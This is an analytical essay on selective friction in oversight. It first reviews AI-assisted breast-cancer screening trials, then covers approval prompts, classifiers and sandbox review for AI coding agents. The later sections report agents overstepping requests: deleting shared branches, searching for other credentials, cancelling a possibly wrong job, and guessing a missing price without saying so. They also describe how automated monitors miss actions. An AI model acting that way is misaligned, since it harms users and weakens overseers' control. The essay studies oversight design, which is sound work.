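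*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years.

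| | Second reader only at score 10, with AI | Two readers for every scan, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, they saved about 970 hours.

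The trial is strong evidence for the screening procedure as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of choosing which scans get a second reader. Readers in the AI group also had risk scores and marks, which probably account for the extra cancers detected, since removing a reader is unlikely to increase detection. A third group with the same AI and two readers for every scan would have shown how many cancers the programme missed by reading most scans only once.

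### Where the cancers were

Lång and colleagues' results for the first 80,000 women allow a rough estimate of that loss. The table covers the AI group, except for 306 scans that the program failed to score. The last column assumes that a second reader adds about 9% to the cancers found at every score, equivalent to 0.44 per 1,000 at this programme's detection rate.

| AI score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found | Second readings per extra cancer (estimate) |
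|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 160 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 2,200 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 | over 50,000 |

On this estimate, second readings of all the scans that scored below 10 would have found three or four more cancers in about 37,000 readings. Nearly all the benefit would have come from scans that scored 8 or 9, where a second reading finds about as many cancers per reading as it does in ordinary double reading. A programme that considers double reading worthwhile on average therefore has a reason to read those scans twice too, which would add about 6,400 readings to the 46,345 that the AI group needed.

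In this table, the top score went to 7% of scans, which contained 85% of the cancers. That may overstate how well the trigger works, because the table counts only cancers that somebody found, and people were more likely to find a cancer on a scan with a high score and two readers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the program, applied to old scans, gave the top score to 87–90% of cancers found at screening and 45% of interval cancers. If those shares held in the trial's control group, the program would have given its top score to about 77% of that group's 355 known cancers.

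The other 80 or so cancers would have had lower scores. Two radiologists working without AI would have found only about 30 of them at screening, and about 50 would have appeared later. Cancers that the AI scores low are often hard for people to see too, which is another reason a second reader adds little on those scans.

The program may also be weaker on some kinds of cancer. Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI group than in the control group (31 versus 40), although they found more of most other kinds. Hernström and colleagues note that lobular cancers can look subtle on a mammogram. The difference could easily be due to chance, and a study of older scans did not support the idea that the program gives these cancers low scores.

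### A deliberate spillover

Lång and colleagues wanted readers to relax somewhat when they saw no warning, an effect that worries most designers. They showed readers the scores, hoping that knowing how rare cancer was among low-scored scans would make them less willing to recall those women and more willing to recall women with high scores.

The total number of false alarms did not fall, so the first half of this plan had no visible benefit. Readers still recalled some women whose scans had low scores. Among the first 80,000 women, they recalled 259 in the AI group with scores of 1 to 7, some because they had reported symptoms. Six of the 259 had cancer. In the full trial, readers recalled only 39% of the women whose scans were in the riskiest group, even though they had been told to recall them unless the alarm was obviously false.

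Readers showed no sign of becoming careless as the trial went on. The AI group found 20% more cancers than the other group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI. But the trial lasted only 20 months, and most of the readers had years of experience. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much. Such evidence now exists, and many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

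### Cancers that appeared later

If single readers had missed many cancers on low-scored scans, some of those cancers would have been diagnosed later as interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers given the reduced workload. The result narrowly met that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

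ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction. The gap is 11 cancers, which could be due to chance. The same is true of the more striking difference in aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). The trial is good evidence that the method did not cause a large increase in interval cancers, but it did not establish that the method prevents them.

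Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of what readers miss, because many were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37. At that rate, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group were visible at screening but missed. The top of the confidence interval allows for about 17 more interval cancers in the AI group than in the control group. If all of those were visible at screening, such misses would have risen by more than half. That is unlikely, given that the AI group had fewer interval cancers, but the trial can't rule it out.

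Totals for each group can also hide opposite changes, since readers may have missed fewer cancers on high-scoring scans and more on low-scoring ones. Comparing interval cancers at each score would show the two changes separately, but this requires scores for the control group's scans, which the AI did not analyse during the trial.

The rise in the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, also needs careful interpretation. The groups were random and nearly equal in size, so they should have had about the same number of cancers, yet 420 were found in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Apart from chance, the extra 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have been found after the two years or never. Finding them early could save lives, or it could lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. Either way, they raise the share found at screening without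 preventing an interval cancer. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, the share would still have risen to 78.4%, about two-thirds of the actual increase.

### A prompt for readers who disagree with the AI

The German PRAIM study kept two readers for every scan and used AI to direct their attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

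The software labelled the least suspicious 57% of scans "normal" in the reader's worklist. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5% but did not tell the reader at first. If the reader found nothing suspicious in one of these scans, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the reader had to accept or reject the alert. The remaining scans had neither a label nor an alert.

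The alert is selective friction with an unusually precise trigger, because it appears only when the AI rates a scan as highly suspicious and the reader does not. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 scans scored high enough to trigger it, but it appeared on only 2,233 because readers had already flagged the rest. Readers accepted the alert 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 therefore led to a diagnosis, and these cancers made up 12% of all those found in the group.

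Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because for more than half the women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI software, and the other might have spotted some of these cancers without it. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers. The researchers planned to examine them after two to three years of follow-up.

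### Readers who chose when to use the AI

Radiologists in PRAIM decided for each scan whether to use the AI software, so the study was not a randomised trial. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report with the software. The worklist showed the "normal" labels before radiologists chose. Some used the AI software to read the scans labelled normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images of a scan together, a feature that helps with suspicious cases.

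The control group therefore had more than its share of suspicious scans, which made the AI look less useful than it was. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to give the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and whether the AI had labelled them normal. The adjusted rates were 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

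More than half the apparent benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. Several alternative methods gave similar answers, and so many cancers were found after an alert that a real gain is likely. But the adjustment treats all scans without a "normal" label alike. Among those scans, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough to trigger the alert, so some imbalance may remain, this time in the AI's favour. MASAI assigned its groups at random, which avoids this problem, and its similar result is the best reason to believe PRAIM's.

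Finding some of the extra cancers may not have helped the women. PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but 0.6 per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. In MASAI, 23 of the 76 extra cancers were in situ, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade. Prompting people to look again will turn up more borderline cases as well as more serious ones.

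### What happened on scans labelled normal

The software in PRAIM also classified the control group's scans, so readers' findings on scans it labelled normal can be compared between the two groups.

| Scans labelled normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsies | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
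| Cancers found per 10,000 scans | 1.3 | 2.3 |

At the control group's rate, readers in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers on these scans, 16 more than they did. This shortfall is consistent with the label making readers less careful. But readers in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of the women, so the label did not simply stop them from recalling women.

The readers' choice of software is another possible explanation for the difference. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a scan labelled normal had a reason to finish the report in the usual program, where it was easier to share annotations with colleagues at a consensus meeting. Such scans, and any cancers on them, could have ended up in the control group. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference could also be due to chance. Even if the label caused readers to miss all 16, that would be a small loss compared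 with the 204 cancers found after alerts.

Readers in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on scans labelled normal and 67 on the rest. The median was 99 seconds for scans that set off the alert and 16 for those labelled normal. The researchers could not time readers who used other software, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the label. Scans without suspicious features may be quicker to read regardless of the label.

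Reading the AI group's normal scans at 39 seconds each would take one reader about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. Reading the scans with alerts would take less than an hour per cancer, even at five minutes per scan.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect of leaving scans labelled normal unread. The adjusted gain in cancers found would be almost the same (16.7% instead of 17.6%), and recalls would be 15% lower than in the control group instead of 2.5% lower. In the AI group, the programme would have missed 20 more cancers and avoided 1,885 false alarms.

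That sounds like a good trade-off, but it accounts only for the cancers that readers found. They may have missed others on the same scans, and counting those would require data on interval cancers. A programme that stopped reading these scans would also lose its routine check on whether the AI labels them correctly. If new equipment or a software update made the AI worse, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later.

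Some groups of women may be more likely to get a misleadingly low score. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined women with previous breast surgery or a marker clip left from a biopsy. Among 18 interval cancers, the AI had rated eight of the earlier scans low risk and one high risk. It had marked the site of the cancer in three.

### Experiments on cancers without a mark

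Laboratory results on unmarked cancers are much less reassuring. Researchers have studied the problem since before modern AI, using computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Kunar (2022) sums up the earlier experiments in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reporting that people searched better when the marks were right and worse when the marks were wrong.

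Newer software can have the same effect. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from Britain's national screening programme read 60 cases, then read the same cases six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. According to Imaging Technology News (2023), an earlier study found that wrong AI advice impaired mammogram readers at every level of expertise.

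The fall would be alarming even if the true figure were half as big. But no group read the cases twice without AI, and readers also correctly cleared more of the healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, 39% in the second round, up from 21% in the first. If they had blindly followed the marks, they would have recalled more of those women. Readers may have become less willing to recall anyone the second time, which would explain part of the fall. Alternatively, the low scores that the AI gave some of its marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy scan with three marks, scored at 10% to 35%, on which the number of readers who raised a false alarm dropped from six to two.

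The eye-tracking suggests that readers kept looking. On cancers the AI missed, they paused on 0.44 spots per second, down from 0.47. A change that small is unlikely to account for a 32-point drop. More likely, they looked at the right place and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

In another experiment, marks did change where people looked. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms with and without AI. According to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers with AI spent longer on the cancers, looked at less of the breast and were more accurate overall. Accuracy can therefore improve while unmarked areas get less attention. In the second paper's own small test on chest X-rays, readers took longer with marks and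 their gaze changed in a different way, so the pattern may depend on the task or the display.

Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers there than six radiologists did when they read the same scans in a session where half the cases had cancer. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe notes that removing half the scans from a screening workload would only double the rate of cancer in the rest, from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Cancer rates differed far more between MASAI's score groups. Readers found cancer in 7% of scans that scored 10 and 0.02% of those that scored 1 to 7, and they knew which group each scan was in.

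### How both results can be true

The experiments and the screening studies partly measure different things. Taib and colleagues report results for cancers that the AI missed, while MASAI's main results cover all cancers. If an AI misses 20% of cancers and readers' catch rate on those falls by 32 points, the overall catch rate drops by 6.4 points, but a gain of 8 points on the other 80% would offset this. MASAI's favourable totals could therefore include a loss on cancers the AI missed. Taib and colleagues' experiment makes that loss look more important than it would be in practice, because they deliberately chose a test set in which the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers.

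More selective triggers also help. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested older software that marked 82% of healthy cases and found the site of only 16 of 31 interval cancers. With that software, 19 radiologists caught more cancers (42% of readings, up from 32%) but also recalled more healthy women (24%, up from 17%). Marking so many cases is close to asking for extra review of every scan. PRAIM's alert was ready to appear on only 1.5% of scans, so a reader had good reason to take it seriously.

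In both MASAI and PRAIM, at least one person still read every scan. This limits the harm from a wrongly low score, but less so if the reader has already decided the scan is harmless.

The timing of AI marks may matter as much as their accuracy. Kunar compared marks that appeared with the image and marks that appeared only after people had searched it themselves. People missed fewer cancers overall when the marks came second, with no increase in false alarms. MASAI's marks and PRAIM's alerts also came after the reader's own search. Having readers answer first seems to work better here than in some of the experiments on blanket forcing, perhaps because the marks or alerts then show them a specific place to look. Letting readers decide whether to see the marks works less well. When Kunar offered that choice, few people chose to see them.

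However, the delay protected readers only from the marks. In both studies, they saw a score or a "normal" label before they began, and the evidence that early information can harm the search applies to those too. A designer could use the score to decide which scans get a second reader but hide it from each reader until they have made a first judgement. MASAI's designers gave up that protection because they hoped the bias from seeing the score early would help. Designers could also test the wording, since "normal" is a stronger message than a risk score of 3, and *The message matters* reports that changes to a CAD system's yes-or-no recommendation affect how many cancers people detect.

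Gommers said in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* that her team is working on ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that radiologists would see its advice only when it is likely to help.

It is not yet known how many visible cancers readers miss on low-scored scans because of the score. Ordinary screening will take a long time to show this, since readers found only one cancer in about 5,000 such scans. The method Evans and colleagues used would be faster. A programme could mix old scans with known cancers and low AI scores into the daily worklist, show the score on a random half of them, and compare how many cancers readers catch with and without it.

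## Approval prompts for AI agents that act on a user's behalf

In the breast-screening studies, at least one person still looked at every scan, but companies that make AI agents have begun to remove people from most checks. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. A wrong action can do damage before anyone sees a result, so agents commonly ask users for permission first.

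Asking for approval before every action is blanket friction, and the prompts add up quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that it took about 10 actions on average for each user instruction, and sometimes more than 100. Most such actions are harmless, but users who approve them one by one can face hundreds of prompts in a session (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

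### What people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all of those commands may deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated reviewer, which Anthropic now offers in place of the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

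Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the cry-wolf effect from airport security, although the people who clicked through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who read least. The testers had less to lose than they would on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Real users may well refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to refuse more than six times that share to match the automated reviewer.

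Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that each prompt takes five seconds. With a catch rate of 13.6%, users would answer about 7,400 prompts, which would take 10 hours, for each dangerous command they stopped. With a catch rate of 5%, they would spend 28 hours. Under the designer's rule, prompts could still be worthwhile for commands that might wipe a company's database, but not for ordinary commands.

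Approval prompts make checking hard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most show a raw command on a single line, which gives less information than a preview of a file edit or a summary of a plan. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what is in the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effect of the command clear, with some reports counted in both groups.

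People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

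That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

Even developers who review code carefully approve some agent actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often did this for at least one kind of action. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did it more often than those who did not. They may use agents more, but the result gives little reason to expect that warning people about the risks will make them read the prompts.

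### How Claude Code's auto mode chooses

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and in August began making it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the mode sorts actions into three tiers.

Actions in the lowest tier, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. Actions the user has allowed with a narrow rule also run unchecked, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any command. Edits inside the project folder form the middle tier and also run unchecked, because users can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. Everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action before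 it runs.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model evaluates it again, reasoning step by step before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so these cannot affect its decision, however persuasive they are.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the manual prompts return.

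| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions wrongly allowed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks wrongly allowed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the fast filter alone would block about 9 of them, along with 850 harmless ones. The second stage would cut the harmless blocks to about 40 but let through one more dangerous action. Only about one in six of the remaining blocks would be correct. People who saw that many false alarms might start to dismiss them, but in auto mode most blocks go back to the agent, which usually finds another way to proceed.

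The 17% figure is rough because it comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes has not necessarily approved overwriting the project's history.

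Anthropic's engineers describe auto mode as a clear improvement for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off, but arguably a step back for those who read every prompt carefully. The tester study suggests that few people do. It also suggests that a person may add little as a second check, since testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands it missed seem to have been hard for people to spot too, like the cancers that screening software scores low.

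Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model did the grading, and users who chose different modes may have been doing different work. Anthropic also gives no rates for sessions its systems did not flag.

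### OpenAI's boundary

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, selects actions for review based on where they take place. It works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. When it needs to go beyond the sandbox, a feature called Auto-review sends the request to a separate agent instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times.

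The reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in artificial cases where an agent went too far. This does not show that it is better than auto mode, which blocked 83% of a small set of real overreaching actions. Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a comparison with users' own approvals. Because users approve nearly everything, this is good evidence that the reviewer rarely obstructs users but weak evidence of safety.

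A sandbox sets firm limits that do not depend on a model's judgement, but the reviewer never examines what happens inside it. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, advises users to adjust the sandbox boundary with narrow exceptions when too many routine actions need review, rather than rely on the reviewer to approve the same harmless requests forever. This amounts to improving what triggers a review before adding more checks.

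### Stakes instead of confidence

Both products choose which actions need approval mainly by what could go wrong, and neither relies on how confident the agent is. Part of that is whether anyone can undo the action. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A tool that asked for approval only on those would interrupt its user about once every 125 actions.

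Another consideration is whether the action goes beyond the request. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Tools can also check whether an action involves money, credentials or other people. After a login error, one agent began searching for other credentials, which its user might have intended for a different task. Another, told to "cancel my job", chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a Microsoft Research study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), examines Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that asks for approval before consequential steps such as a payment.

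These triggers are close to the limits users set themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access, but much less so with sensitive data, special privileges, destructive actions or anything outside the task.

A confidence trigger could easily miss the incidents above, because in each the agent acted on a plausible reading of what its user wanted and may have shown no sign of doubt. Claude Code stops to ask questions when a request is unclear, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Those questions help when the model detects ambiguity, but not when it wrongly treats an action as authorised.

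Stakes are often easier to detect than errors because they depend on facts that a tool can look up, such as who owns a file, whether a backup exists or whether a website is public. To detect an error, the tool would need to have the right answer. Triggering prompts by stakes also works better for agents than for hospitals, where nearly everything is high-stakes. An agent's actions range from reading a file to deleting a database, so the trigger can pick out the few that are high-stakes.

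*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a simple click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation, so a tool has to check what authority an action carries and how easily someone could reverse it. The same upload can be routine or a serious leak depending on where the file ends up, which is why auto mode checks whether the destination is public.

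Judging whether the user wanted the action is harder, as auto mode's misses show. Asking users to write their own rules in advance may not help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Salerno and colleagues report that users' own rules blocked less overreach than either automated review or approval of each action, and that people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. The researchers also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A tool that learned rules from approvals given out of fatigue would keep allowing actions that users had approved by mistake.

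These triggers also fail to catch ordinary mistakes. Both products let a wrong line of code in the project folder through without review because it is easy to reverse, but someone has to notice the mistake before they can reverse it.

### Noticing what an agent got wrong

People may not notice because they check less when the stakes seem low, time is short or they trust the AI, as Dissanayake and colleagues found in their October 2026 interviews. Users also checked less after a run of good results. Some chose to do so, while others realised it only after something had gone wrong. Several described approving commands or asking for fixes without thinking about the content, so a record of frequent clicks and messages is poor evidence of oversight.

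In their coding experiment, people went beyond the required automatic check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect. They produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 tasks, and recognised it in 30 of those. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the problem, but testing a charge with an equal refund would. A prompt that only asked people to check again would have done little to help those who ran the wrong test.

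A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the difference is suggestive at best. If it holds up, a warning early in a session will not keep people alert for the rest of it.

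A better display might help people find errors, and the Microsoft researchers tried to design one in three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one, and only three people noticed.

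The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study tested the designs on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

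For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with links to the agent's detailed record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
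| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row, calculated from the reported averages, is more discouraging than the headline accuracy. The new interface did not help people catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected with the original interface. The time saving could be due to chance in a study this small, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger.

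The interface may have raised confidence because it put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as met, even when it had not been met. The green marks on search answers carry the same risk. Participants could do the task themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not do this in everyday use.

### The case for friction at high-stakes moments

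Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that the problem gets worse with use. Supervising an agent takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the work, and they contend that long use of automation erodes all three. They propose "strategic friction". Before a consequential step, a tool could require explicit verification, offer several options instead of one recommendation, or ask what assumption the approval depends on. It could also have people record their own view before they see the agent's.

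Selective friction would reserve careful review for decisions that need human judgement. Clear limits would define what an agent may do without approval, automatic checks would cover what a machine can verify, and people would review related actions in batches. Employers would schedule breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, and would plant errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention.

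Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the mental effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference in the task is a stronger argument than the evidence of lasting mental decline, which rests partly on self-reports and on early research into essay writing. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than less experienced users do, which at least hints that people adapt.

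Others object that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no display eliminates the fatigue of a long session. The Microsoft results support their point about misplaced trust.

The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has shown this will happen, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also warn that if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training AI on human approval could reward agents for confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

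These replies make a stronger case for human oversight than for any particular kind of friction. The paper presents an argument without experimental evidence, and the studies of cognitive forcing had mixed results even on simple tasks. The paper also does not compare its proposals with automated review like that in Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but in its tester study ordinary prompts achieved little. A more demanding check might do better because it would be rare and look different from the prompts people have learned to click through.

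Plans may be a better place to ask for careful review than individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They also make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so reviewing a plan involves decisions they are already thinking about. But users may reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because they caught a mistake. Approving a plan also does not protect against errors in carrying it out, which participants in the Microsoft studies often missed because the overall process looked sensible.
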